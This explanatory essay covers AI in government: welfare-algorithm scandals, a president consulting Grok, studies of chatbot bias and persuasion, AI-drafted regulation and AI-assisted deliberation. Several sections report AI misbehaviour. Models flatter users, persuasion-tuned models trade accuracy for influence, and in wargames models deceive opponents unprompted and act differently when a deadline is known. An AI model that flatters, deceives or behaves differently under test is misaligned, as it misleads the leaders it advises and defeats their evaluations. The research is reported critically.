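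The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, compared with an estimate of about 26,000 when the cabinet fell. Many were still waiting for a decision on losses above the minimum. Assessing what a family lost in an eviction eight years ago takes far longer than making the decision that caused the loss. Palmen, whose memo the authority had ignored, had by 2025 become the junior minister in charge of redress for the victims.

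### Where correction broke down

Simple rules can go uncorrected for years even when specialists can understand and check them, as happened in Australia. Averaging can be explained in a paragraph, and the officials who compared debts in 2014, the tribunal members and the outside lawyers all found serious fault with it. The people billed for the supposed debts had more trouble checking them because the notices did not show the calculation. The scheme lasted because nobody who had found the error could reverse it for everyone. A tribunal member could cancel one debt, but the power to stop the scheme belonged to ministers and senior officials who had promised savings from it.

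In the Dutch case, officials could not understand why the model had chosen a file, which made it harder for them to check its choices. For years, parents could not get the courts to reverse demands to repay benefits. Explaining the scores would have helped expose the use of nationality, but it would not have changed the law on reclaiming benefits, which was already public.

The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address some of these faults. They call for agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear path to a review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. They also call for the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level rulings. Had such rulings been published at the time, the public might have seen by 2017 that people were repeatedly winning their cases. Another recommendation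 proposes a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions, but it does not mention a power to suspend them. Without that power, an auditor could have done little more about Robodebt than repeat what the department's own analysis had shown in 2014.

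## Chatbots as advisers to heads of government

The Australian and Dutch agencies left memos and legal advice that later inquiries could find, but a leader who consults a chatbot in private may leave no comparable record. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a profile of Donald Trump published by TIME on 1 October 2026, described an undisclosed meeting between the president and Elon Musk in December 2025. Trump reportedly spent hours in the Oval Office asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy.

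*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes TIME's account of Trump asking Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. US forces seized Maduro the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. According to officials, Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

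The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official who was in the room. There is no public transcript, so outsiders don't know how Trump worded the question, what else he asked about Venezuela, or which version of Grok he used.

There is no evidence that the chatbot's answer determined the operation, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* points out. Trump was already using force against Venezuela when he asked, and the reported answer forecast public opinion but did not recommend capturing anyone. The answer may have made him more confident, or he may have enjoyed its support for a decision he had already made.

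The celebrations are weak evidence that Grok is a good adviser. Maduro was widely disliked, so many people could have made the same forecast, and the claim that "many Venezuelans" would celebrate would have been right even if only a small minority had. The answer as reported also left out harder questions, such as who would govern afterwards. A leader who judges an adviser by one easy success may trust it too much on the next question, where a mistake could be irreversible.

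### Who owns the president's prompts

On 28 October, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump asking whether he had really been taking advice from Grok. In their letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), they argue that anything he or his staff typed into a chatbot for official purposes, and the answers they received, belong to the United States. The letter covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok.

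The argument rests on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which gives the state ownership of documentary material that the president or his immediate staff create or receive in activities relating to his official duties. The president creates a prompt when he types it and receives the answer, so a question about capturing a foreign leader seems to fit the definition easily. Questions about his legacy are less clear, since some might be personal. If Trump used Musk's phone or account, the White House may also never have had a copy of the conversation.

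In their letter, the lawmakers also raised concerns about security and outside influence. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they asked, among other things, whether vendors can read White House prompts, keep them, or train models on them, and what stops staff from entering classified information. These are sensible questions about any adviser that runs on a private company's servers. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a president's prompts what he is considering before he has decided.

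Other parts of the letter go beyond the evidence. It complains that Trump consulted Grok but not Congress about Venezuela, although nobody has shown that he used the chat to consult Grok on whether to attack. It also cites reports that a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in an intelligence assessment, after which US forces prepared to intercept the ship, and that the military's overreliance on AI contributed to a strike on an Iranian school. Neither report shows that Grok was involved. The ship case does illustrate how a chatbot's mistake can reach a commander who never used the chatbot, through a human analyst's report.

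The White House replied that it "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats*. This gives limited assurance because the administration disputes what the law requires. The Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional in April. A federal judge, John Bates, ruled against the administration, which appealed, as KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports. At the hearing on 16 October, the appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his papers would end, according to Foretek (2026), in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

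Raskin and Garcia had asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. As members of the minority they could not compel one, and the deadline passed with no public sign of one. In the same week, the White House warned that Democrats' planned investigations might amount to "blatant criminality", as KSL's *The Latest* reports. On 18 November, after Garcia and others had sent officials new demands to preserve documents, the White House counsel replied that nobody had to comply yet because Democrats did not chair the committees. CNN's *Democrats send letters to dozens of Trump officials and allies* (2026) describes these demands, which concerned matters such as the Trump family's business dealings and the war with Iran rather than chatbots in particular.

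That objection will soon no longer apply. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. But even a complete transcript would show only what Trump asked and what Grok answered, not whether he would have acted differently without the answer.

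### A second opinion in Sweden

Sweden had a milder version of this dispute in August 2025. The prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. He said he wanted a second opinion on questions such as what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that he didn't enter sensitive information. Critics included Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

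Swedes had not voted for Kristersson's civil servants either, and he remained answerable for how he used their advice. Asking for the opposite view is also one of the better ways to use a chatbot. Officials who depend on a prime minister for promotion may hesitate to tell him his plan is bad, but a chatbot has no career at stake and can produce ten objections in a minute. Kristersson also named the systems he used and explained why he used them, so voters and journalists could question him about it. They could not assess how much the answers changed his mind, and he may not have known himself.

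### How advice can steer a decision

A chatbot can steer a leader by what it leaves out of a single answer, as well as by the options it lists. Suppose a president asks a chatbot how another country's people would react to the removal of their leader. The answer may accurately describe the leader's unpopularity but omit the army, the neighbouring states and the likely successor. The president would then have a more favourable impression of the removal than a full briefing would have given him, partly because he asked only about public feeling. An experienced diplomat would probably raise the other matters unprompted. A chatbot may do so too, but a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell when it has left something out.

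Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers and people like being told they are right. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering models more. These findings weaken the idea that a chatbot will give a leader the frank opinion his staff are afraid to give. Kristersson's method of asking for the opposite view is a partial defence, but a leader who wants reassurance has no reason to use it.

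The company that runs a chatbot can change its answers for everyone at once. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on Musk's social network X. House Judiciary Committee Democrats attribute this to changes Musk made to stop Grok from giving "politically correct" answers. They quote Grok's own explanation to that effect, which is poor evidence because a language model can't observe how its makers have altered it. The company blamed a faulty update that was active for 16 hours and made Grok imitate users' extremist posts. In both accounts, a change at the company altered the chatbot's political statements within days.

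People noticed that change because the results were grotesque. A small shift in how a model describes tariffs, or a rival of its owner, would be much harder to detect. The owner could make this shift through the system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. So an archive of the president's prompts and the model's answers would be incomplete unless it also recorded the model's version and its hidden instructions. Investigators who later asked a newer version the same question might get a different answer and learn little about the original answer.

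A chatbot's influence also grows as more officials use it. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that Grok is spreading through the federal government despite objections from more than 30 civic groups. The health department, the Treasury and the federal personnel office use it to varying degrees, and the agriculture department is sponsoring its application for a higher security authorisation. If a president's staff and two departments all ask Grok about the same sanctions, the president may receive three matching reports and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Some agencies want models to draft regulations as well as give advice.

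Buying chatbots from several vendors is only a partial safeguard against error, because a second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of many models. They found that, on one widely used set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

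All of this can happen even if the chatbot, unlike the AI advisers in some fictional takeover scenarios, doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Officials also keep formal control, since they can reject the chatbot's answers.

### Experiments on bias and persuasion

In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues tested whether people reject slanted advice. They recruited 299 Americans, roughly half Democrats and half Republicans, and assigned each to one of three versions of a chatbot. They had instructed one version to respond as a radical left-wing Democrat, one as a radical right-wing Republican and one as a neutral citizen. Participants did not know which version they had.

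In one task, participants gave their opinions on subjects that few people know much about, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the zoning of apartment buildings. They discussed each subject with the chatbot and then gave their opinions again. In the other task, they played a city's mayor and proposed how to divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They discussed the proposal with the chatbot and then settled on a final budget.

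People tended to move towards the chatbot's politics in both tasks, even when they belonged to the other party. For example, Democrats who talked to the conservative version shifted money in the direction it favoured. Many exchanged only about five messages with it. The conservative version often did this by stressing safety and veterans, which drew attention away from education and welfare. Participants who knew more about AI shifted only somewhat less.

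The budget task is closer to a minister's work than most persuasion experiments are, because participants had to divide a fixed sum. But they had no advisers, voters or consequences to face, and the researchers measured only the immediate effect. The researchers also gave the chatbots extreme instructions that a commercial vendor would be unlikely to choose. A head of government will have firmer opinions than these participants had about covenant marriage, but a busy leader would probably rely on a chatbot most for obscure subjects.

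Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments on persuasion for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These methods also tended to make the models less accurate. This matters for advice to governments because a reply full of figures looks like a good briefing, and an official who has no time to check the figures can judge it only by its appearance.

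In the June 2026 preprint *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are more informative than agreement with a survey statement because people had to give up money.

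These systems were told to persuade, unlike ordinary chatbots, which are told to help. The results therefore show what a vendor or an intruder could do with a leader's chatbot, but they are a poor guide to how it would affect the leader when nobody is trying to influence him. The experiment by Fisher and colleagues is closer to that case, because their chatbot was given only a political identity.

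### Models in the role of the leader

Several researchers have let models make the decisions in simulated international crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) simulated eight fictional countries, all governed by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation and trade agreements to invasion and nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. Some runs began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

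All five models in the study escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even when there was no conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to make a model helpful and safe. One of its explanations for using nuclear weapons was that it had them. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023 or earlier. It also had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have behaved better in the same game.

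*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, playing in teams, and language models simulating the same teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. They also poorly reproduced how the experts' backgrounds affected their decisions.

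Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match, so it could promise restraint while attacking. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game also included accidents that made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

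In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options for giving way to the opponent; at most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. The models also reasoned at length about their opponent's beliefs and used deception without being told to. Claude, for instance, usually did what it had signalled while the stakes were low, but went further than it had signalled once the conflict became nuclear.

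There are good reasons to doubt that a model would act this way with real weapons. The designer of a game decides which options exist and what counts as winning, and Payne's crises gave both sides strong reasons not to concede. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat the task as strategic fiction, since its training data contain many war stories and books on deterrence. Payne also ran only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three that he used. Human players in war games sometimes use nuclear weapons too, although no government has used one in war since 1945. Most importantly, no state is known to have given a language model the authority to launch weapons, and a model that advises a leader would have to persuade a person who has much more to lose.

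The games are more useful as a warning about testing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and won none of them. In games with a known deadline, it escalated sharply as the last turn approached and won three quarters of them. A defence ministry that tested it only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was a cautious adviser.

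## Regulations drafted by AI in the United States and the United Arab Emirates

A leader who takes a chatbot's advice still needs officials to turn the decision into binding rules. In the United States, federal agencies write most of these rules under powers from Congress, on subjects ranging from mortgage paperwork to gas pipelines. Two American programmes have tried to hand much of this work to AI, one using it to choose old rules to repeal and the other to draft new ones. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants a single AI system that proposes changes to the law, drafts them and tracks their effects.

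### Choosing rules to repeal

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* obtained a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk had championed. It described an AI tool that would go through about 200,000 federal regulations and select those no longer required by law. The goal was to abolish half of all federal regulations by January 2026, the first anniversary of Donald Trump's inauguration, according to The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025).

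The tool would do most of the selecting, with some feedback from staff, and then draft the repeal documents for government lawyers to edit. *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reports that it had already completed decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation. According to the slides, it had also written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations* reports. DOGE estimated that the repeals could save up to $3.3 trillion a year in compliance costs, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal Deregulation Accelerates with DOGE’s New AI-Powered System*. That estimate is hard to believe, since it equals about a tenth of US annual output.

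Employees at the housing department told the *Post* that AI had recently reviewed its regulations, and one said the tool had misread the law in several places. Even if the tool applied the selection test perfectly, useful rules could fail it, because Congress often allows an agency to make safety rules without requiring any particular one. A rule on smoke alarms in rented homes, for example, could fail the test and still save lives.

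The White House had not formally endorsed the whole plan when the *Post* reported it. By February 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) was calling DOGE "erstwhile". It is unclear how many rules agencies repealed with the tool's help.

### Transport rules written with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write new rules. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. The staff would do the rest, which one of them understood to mean proofreading. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said that a draft should take no more than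 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. He wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days.

During the demonstration, the presenter typed in a few keywords and Gemini produced what looked like a formal proposal. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. ProPublica reported no other specific fault in an AI draft. The department had also used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not published it, so outsiders could not check it for mistakes.

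Ascher argues that the models would make decisions as well as draft the rules. He relies partly on an official's prediction that people would end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". That official worked in cybersecurity and was speaking at a summit about AI in government generally, so the remark is weak evidence about the rule-writing plan. Ascher's worry is still reasonable, because a few keywords about lights on drones do not specify how bright the lights must be or which drones are exempt. Gemini would have to fill in these details, and a proofreader might not notice that it had made a choice.

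*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (April 2026) still described the department as reportedly planning to use Gemini. The department may have been overstating its progress from the start. A technology official in the administration told ProPublica that the department's claim to lead the government in AI drafting was "very much a marketing thing".

### The UAE's Regulatory Intelligence Office

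In April 2025 the UAE cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect the country's federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI would track the daily effects of laws, regularly suggest changes and make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

A month later, the cabinet's secretariat gave more detail, recorded in UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). AI would help at every stage, from the idea for a regulation to measuring its impact, and would cut the process from months to weeks. Human legislators would approve and issue the regulations. But the secretariat also wanted to enforce laws immediately through direct connections to government databases. This would go well beyond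 drafting, because such a system could block a company's permit before any official had looked at the case.

A white paper written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC followed in January 2026. It keeps people as the decision-makers "at every critical point", according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UAE's principles put coherence and clarity ahead of faster law, which fits awkwardly with the government's emphasis on speed. Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports that the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the country had changed 90 per cent of its laws in four years, so reviewers may already be busy.

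The system was still under development in November 2026. Al Hammadi said the government hoped to offer it to federal and local bodies the following year and that specialists would review its drafts, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). She repeated the 70 per cent figure, which is a target the government announced before it built the system. The government has not published any test of the drafts or record of errors. Outsiders will have less power to correct a bad draft than in the United States, because the UAE's half-elected national council can debate bills but cannot block them.

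### More pages than anyone can read

Checking a rule takes much longer than generating one. A reviewer has to look up the statutes the rule cites, confirm that the studies it cites exist and support its figures, and work out how it fits with other rules.

Suppose a hypothetical office has four reviewers who can each properly check 50 pages a week. Together they can check 200 pages, or one long draft. The office uses a model to produce five such drafts a week, which takes less than two hours at 20 minutes each. This leaves 800 of the 1,000 new pages unchecked every week. After ten weeks, the backlog is 8,000 pages, which would take the team 40 weeks to check even if no more drafts came in.

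The office can let the drafts wait, but then it loses the speed it wanted. It can trust them and have each reviewer skim 250 pages a week for anything odd. Or it can check 40 random pages of each draft. If a draft has one dangerous error on one page, such as a wrong pressure limit for gas pipelines, the reviewers will miss it four times out of five. If there are three errors on different pages, they will find at least one about half the time and all three less than 1 per cent of the time.

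Sampling is useful for estimating how often the model makes mistakes, and one bad page can be a reason to send back the whole draft. But it is a poor way to catch a rare error in a rule that applies to every pipeline in the country.

Fast drafting doesn't have to cause this problem. The same four people could check a single draft in a week, well within the transport department's 30 days, and staff could spend the time saved on more checking. The problem arises when agencies use the speed to produce more rules, which seems to be what Zerzan wanted when he told colleagues, "We're flooding the zone." His department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers. DOGE's target was even less realistic, since a lawyer who spent one hour on each of 100,000 rules would need about 50 years.

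### What American law asks of a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual steps for making a federal regulation. An agency publishes its proposal and invites written comments from anyone. It must then respond to the significant objections and explain the final rule's legal basis and purpose. People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court, and judges can set it aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher explains that judges applying this test often check a rule closely for factual and logical errors, even though the test sounds lenient.

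These steps can take years. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent change to the limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and regulators had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Drafting a rule in twenty minutes would shorten only part of this work.

Repealing a rule generally requires the same steps as making one. In 1981 the federal transport department's road safety agency dropped a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that manufacturers would mostly install belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency for not explaining why it didn't simply require airbags. A tool that checks only whether a law still requires a rule would not flag that alternative.

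### Reasons written after the choice

Suppose officials decide to let railways inspect the brakes on freight cars half as often because the railways asked, then tell an AI model to write the justification. The model cites a study of brake wear and estimates the savings, and every sentence may be true. During the comment period, an engineer points out that the study covered only new cars. Her objection cannot change the officials' minds, because they never relied on the study and can ask the model for another reason.

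A court might well accept the model's reasons. Under a doctrine named after the *Chenery* cases of the 1940s, judges assess an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted and ignore any its lawyers think of later. Reasons that a model writes before publication would count as the agency's own. But they defeat the purpose of requiring reasons, which is to make an agency test its choice against the evidence and give opponents a real chance of changing that choice.

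Human officials also write justifications for decisions their superiors have already made, and Caputo rightly points out that their reasoning is hard to inspect too. But writing a justification by hand can expose a bad decision. An engineer who has to defend the longer inspection interval may discover that the evidence isn't there and warn her superiors. A model is likely to produce a fluent defence whether or not the evidence supports it. One employee recalled that the presenter at the transport department's demonstration dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", although agencies give their reasons in the preamble.

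The timing of the reasoning matters most. If a model sets out the evidence for several inspection intervals before anyone has chosen one, and the responsible official checks that evidence and is willing to change their mind, the published reasons can be the actual reasons for the decision. Officials could also ask the model to write a preamble defending the opposite decision. If it is as convincing as the first, neither preamble gives them much reason to choose one decision over the other.

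### Cheap expertise for courts and Congress

Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could make agencies easier to oversee. Since the regulation of the railways in the nineteenth century, he says, governments have needed experts to deal with complicated technology, but the judges and legislators who supervise those experts often can't follow their work. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have therefore concentrated on procedure, and agencies have responded by compiling ever longer records to protect themselves from lawsuits. The Supreme Court has recently been taking power away from agencies, which Caputo considers a mistake because the technical questions are just as hard for whoever has to answer them.

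He would rather make the agencies' work easier to understand. A congressional aide could ask an AI system which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, and how the result would change if the agency gave more weight to future harm. A citizen could ask how a proposal would affect her and get help writing an objection that the agency has to address. The answers would cite the agency's record so people could check them. This could be an improvement, since hardly anyone outside the affected industry is likely to read a 200-page preamble now.

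Agencies that use AI themselves would have to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record. It would document what the system does, how the agency tested it, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. Agencies would also have to give public notice of any update that significantly altered the system's decisions. If the system had passed independent audits, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable, although challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw.

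The argument depends on how reliable the checking system is, but the system doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule's record contains 1,000 factual claims, ten of them false. A checker that catches 90 per cent of the false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true ones would give the aide about 59 claims to look up, nine of them false. That is far less work than checking all 1,000, but it helps only if she looks up the flagged claims and remembers that an error may remain among the rest.

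The 90 per cent catch rate is the least certain of these assumptions. If Congress checks a rule with the same model that the agency used to write it, the checker may repeat the drafter's mistakes, and even different models often make the same errors. If it caught only four of the ten false claims, the aide would get about 54 flags instead of 59, and she would have no way of knowing that six errors remained. Researchers could measure the catch rate by planting false claims in old records, though these may be easier to find than a model's own mistakes. Experiments on weaker systems checking stronger ones are still at an early stage.

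A checker that reads only the agency's record will also struggle to notice a study the agency left out. Caputo acknowledges that agencies mostly control these records, and that an agency could design its public chatbot to favour its own proposals. He suggests that an independent body review samples of the chatbot's answers, though sampling could again miss a rare but serious error.

Audits work best where a system makes many similar decisions. An error rate is useful for judging a million disability claims, but a system with a low error rate can still get the pressure limit wrong in the one pipeline rule it drafts. Caputo sees routine claims as the most promising use of AI. For choices about values, such as how much disruption to accept for lower emissions, he wants AI to clarify the options and people to decide.

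He also concedes that AI cannot make legislators supervise an agency if they don't want to. Even willing overseers need the right documents, and an AI system working for Australia's Ombudsman would still have had to get the legal advice on Robodebt from the officials who at first withheld it.

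## Whether people accept policy made by machines

In the cases so far, officials brought AI into government without asking voters, who might have agreed. A few candidates have offered to hand their decisions to a machine if elected, and researchers have let people vote on a rule that an AI system designed. Pollsters have also asked whether AI should replace politicians, and support depends heavily on how they phrase the question.

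### AI candidates and the people behind them

In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let AI shape its policies. Matsuda was human and would have been mayor himself, although an opinion article for TRT World called the candidate a machine. The article reported that he came third with a couple of thousand votes.

Two candidates ran in 2024 on promises to use chatbots in office. Steve Endacott, a British businessman, ran for parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve". Residents could discuss policy with a chatbot version of him, and he promised to vote as a panel of local volunteers told him to. He won 179 votes and came last. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller entered the primary for mayor on behalf of VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology, and promised to let it make the decisions. He won 327 votes, about 3 per cent. If elected, the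 men themselves would have held office, not their chatbots. Endacott's plan was also much less radical than the name "AI Steve" suggests, since the chatbot would have collected opinions and people would have made the final decisions.

Shinji Ishimaru, a former small-town mayor in Japan, founded the party Path to Rebirth in January 2025 without a policy platform. All 42 of its candidates for the Tokyo assembly lost that June, and all ten of its candidates for the upper house lost in July, according to Tokyo Weekender. Ishimaru resigned, and Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who researches AI, won the contest to succeed him. In September, Okumura announced that the party's new leader would be an AI with a penguin avatar.

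Okumura called himself the AI's assistant but remained the nominal leader because the law requires a party's official representative to be human, according to Ukrainian News' *Japanese party plans to appoint AI in form of penguin*. He had not yet decided when or how the AI would start work. TRT World reported that the AI would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among members, but would not dictate their political activities. The party's defeats came before the announcement, so they aren't evidence of whether voters want an AI leader.

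The other results are not much more informative. Unknown independents usually lose regardless of what they promise, and some of the few votes these candidates received may have been jokes or protests. Their promises also had little legal force. If elected, Miller could have ignored VIC whenever he disagreed with it, so his supporters were still choosing a person and trusting him to obey the machine.

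### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, working mainly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained a system to find a rule for sharing money that people would vote for.

Four people played an investment game. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same number, from two to ten. Everyone privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a "referee" then divided it among the players.

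Generous players can lose out. If the referee splits the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin adds 1.6 coins to the fund but gets only 0.4 back, so each player earns most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. Contributions fell over time under this rule. Paying players in proportion to their contributions removes the problem but favours whoever started with more. The referee can instead pay players according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute. This helps the poorer players, but the richer one may then stop contributing.

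For example, suppose the richer player contributes five of her ten coins and the others each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how each rule would divide the fund, and the share of the vote the AI's rule won against each of the others. The vote shares combine games with different starting amounts.

| Rival rule | Richer player gets back | Each poorer player gets back | Vote for the AI's rule |
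|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

To find the AI's rule, the researchers began with records of people playing the game. They trained neural networks to imitate those players by predicting how many coins each would contribute next. These virtual players also voted, usually for the rule that had paid them more relative to their starting coins. The researchers then trained another network, by trial and error over thousands of simulated games, to divide the fund in a way that won more of the virtual players' votes. They tested the rule on new people, added the results to their data and repeated the process.

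In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, in varying order. They then voted on which to use in a final set of rounds for real money. The AI's rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It won the vote overall against all three rivals. But in the most unequal games, it got 47.4 per cent of the vote against the rule in the last row of the table, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

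The researchers trained a second version on virtual players designed to maximise only their own earnings, instead of ones that imitated real people. It directed most of the money to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2 per cent of people preferred the original version. The researchers also gave 61 former players about an hour's training as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The AI's rule won 62.4 per cent of the vote against theirs, partly because the human referees gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

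A later article, *Deep mechanism design*, suggests why the rule also won when everyone started with ten coins. The rule overcompensated generous players, presumably so that people learned sooner that contributing was worthwhile. Some of its popularity may therefore have come from helping newcomers learn the game quickly, an advantage that might fade once people knew the game well.

This experiment is a good argument for using AI to look for policies. The researchers gave the system no memory of earlier rounds so that they could draw its rule as a chart and describe it in words. A parliament could read such a rule, test it and amend it before adopting it. The vote is weaker evidence about whether people would accept a machine in charge, because the players did not know which referee was the AI. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that some players might have preferred a human if they had known.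 They also say that their results do not support "AI government" and that elected people should decide which policies to carry out.

### A machine that looks for common ground

The outcomes of most political arguments can't be measured in money. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used language models to help people in Britain discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Their experiments had 5,734 participants.

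In a typical session, about five people each wrote a short private opinion. One model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined these predictions in a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. The participants then ranked the drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system revised the statement, and the group ranked the new versions. Unlike the players in the investment game, the participants knew that an algorithm was writing the statements.

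To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's advantage over these amateur mediators was modest, and the study did not test professionals.

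Participants' opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. Opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so much of the benefit may have come from collecting private opinions and drafting a shared statement. If so, the machine's main advantage is that it can produce a draft in seconds for any number of groups.

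A common worry is that such systems will write whatever pleases the majority. In divided groups, the minority made up 29 per cent on average, and the first drafts gave minority opinions almost exactly that weight. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 36 per cent. But opinions shifted towards the majority's side more often than towards the minority's.

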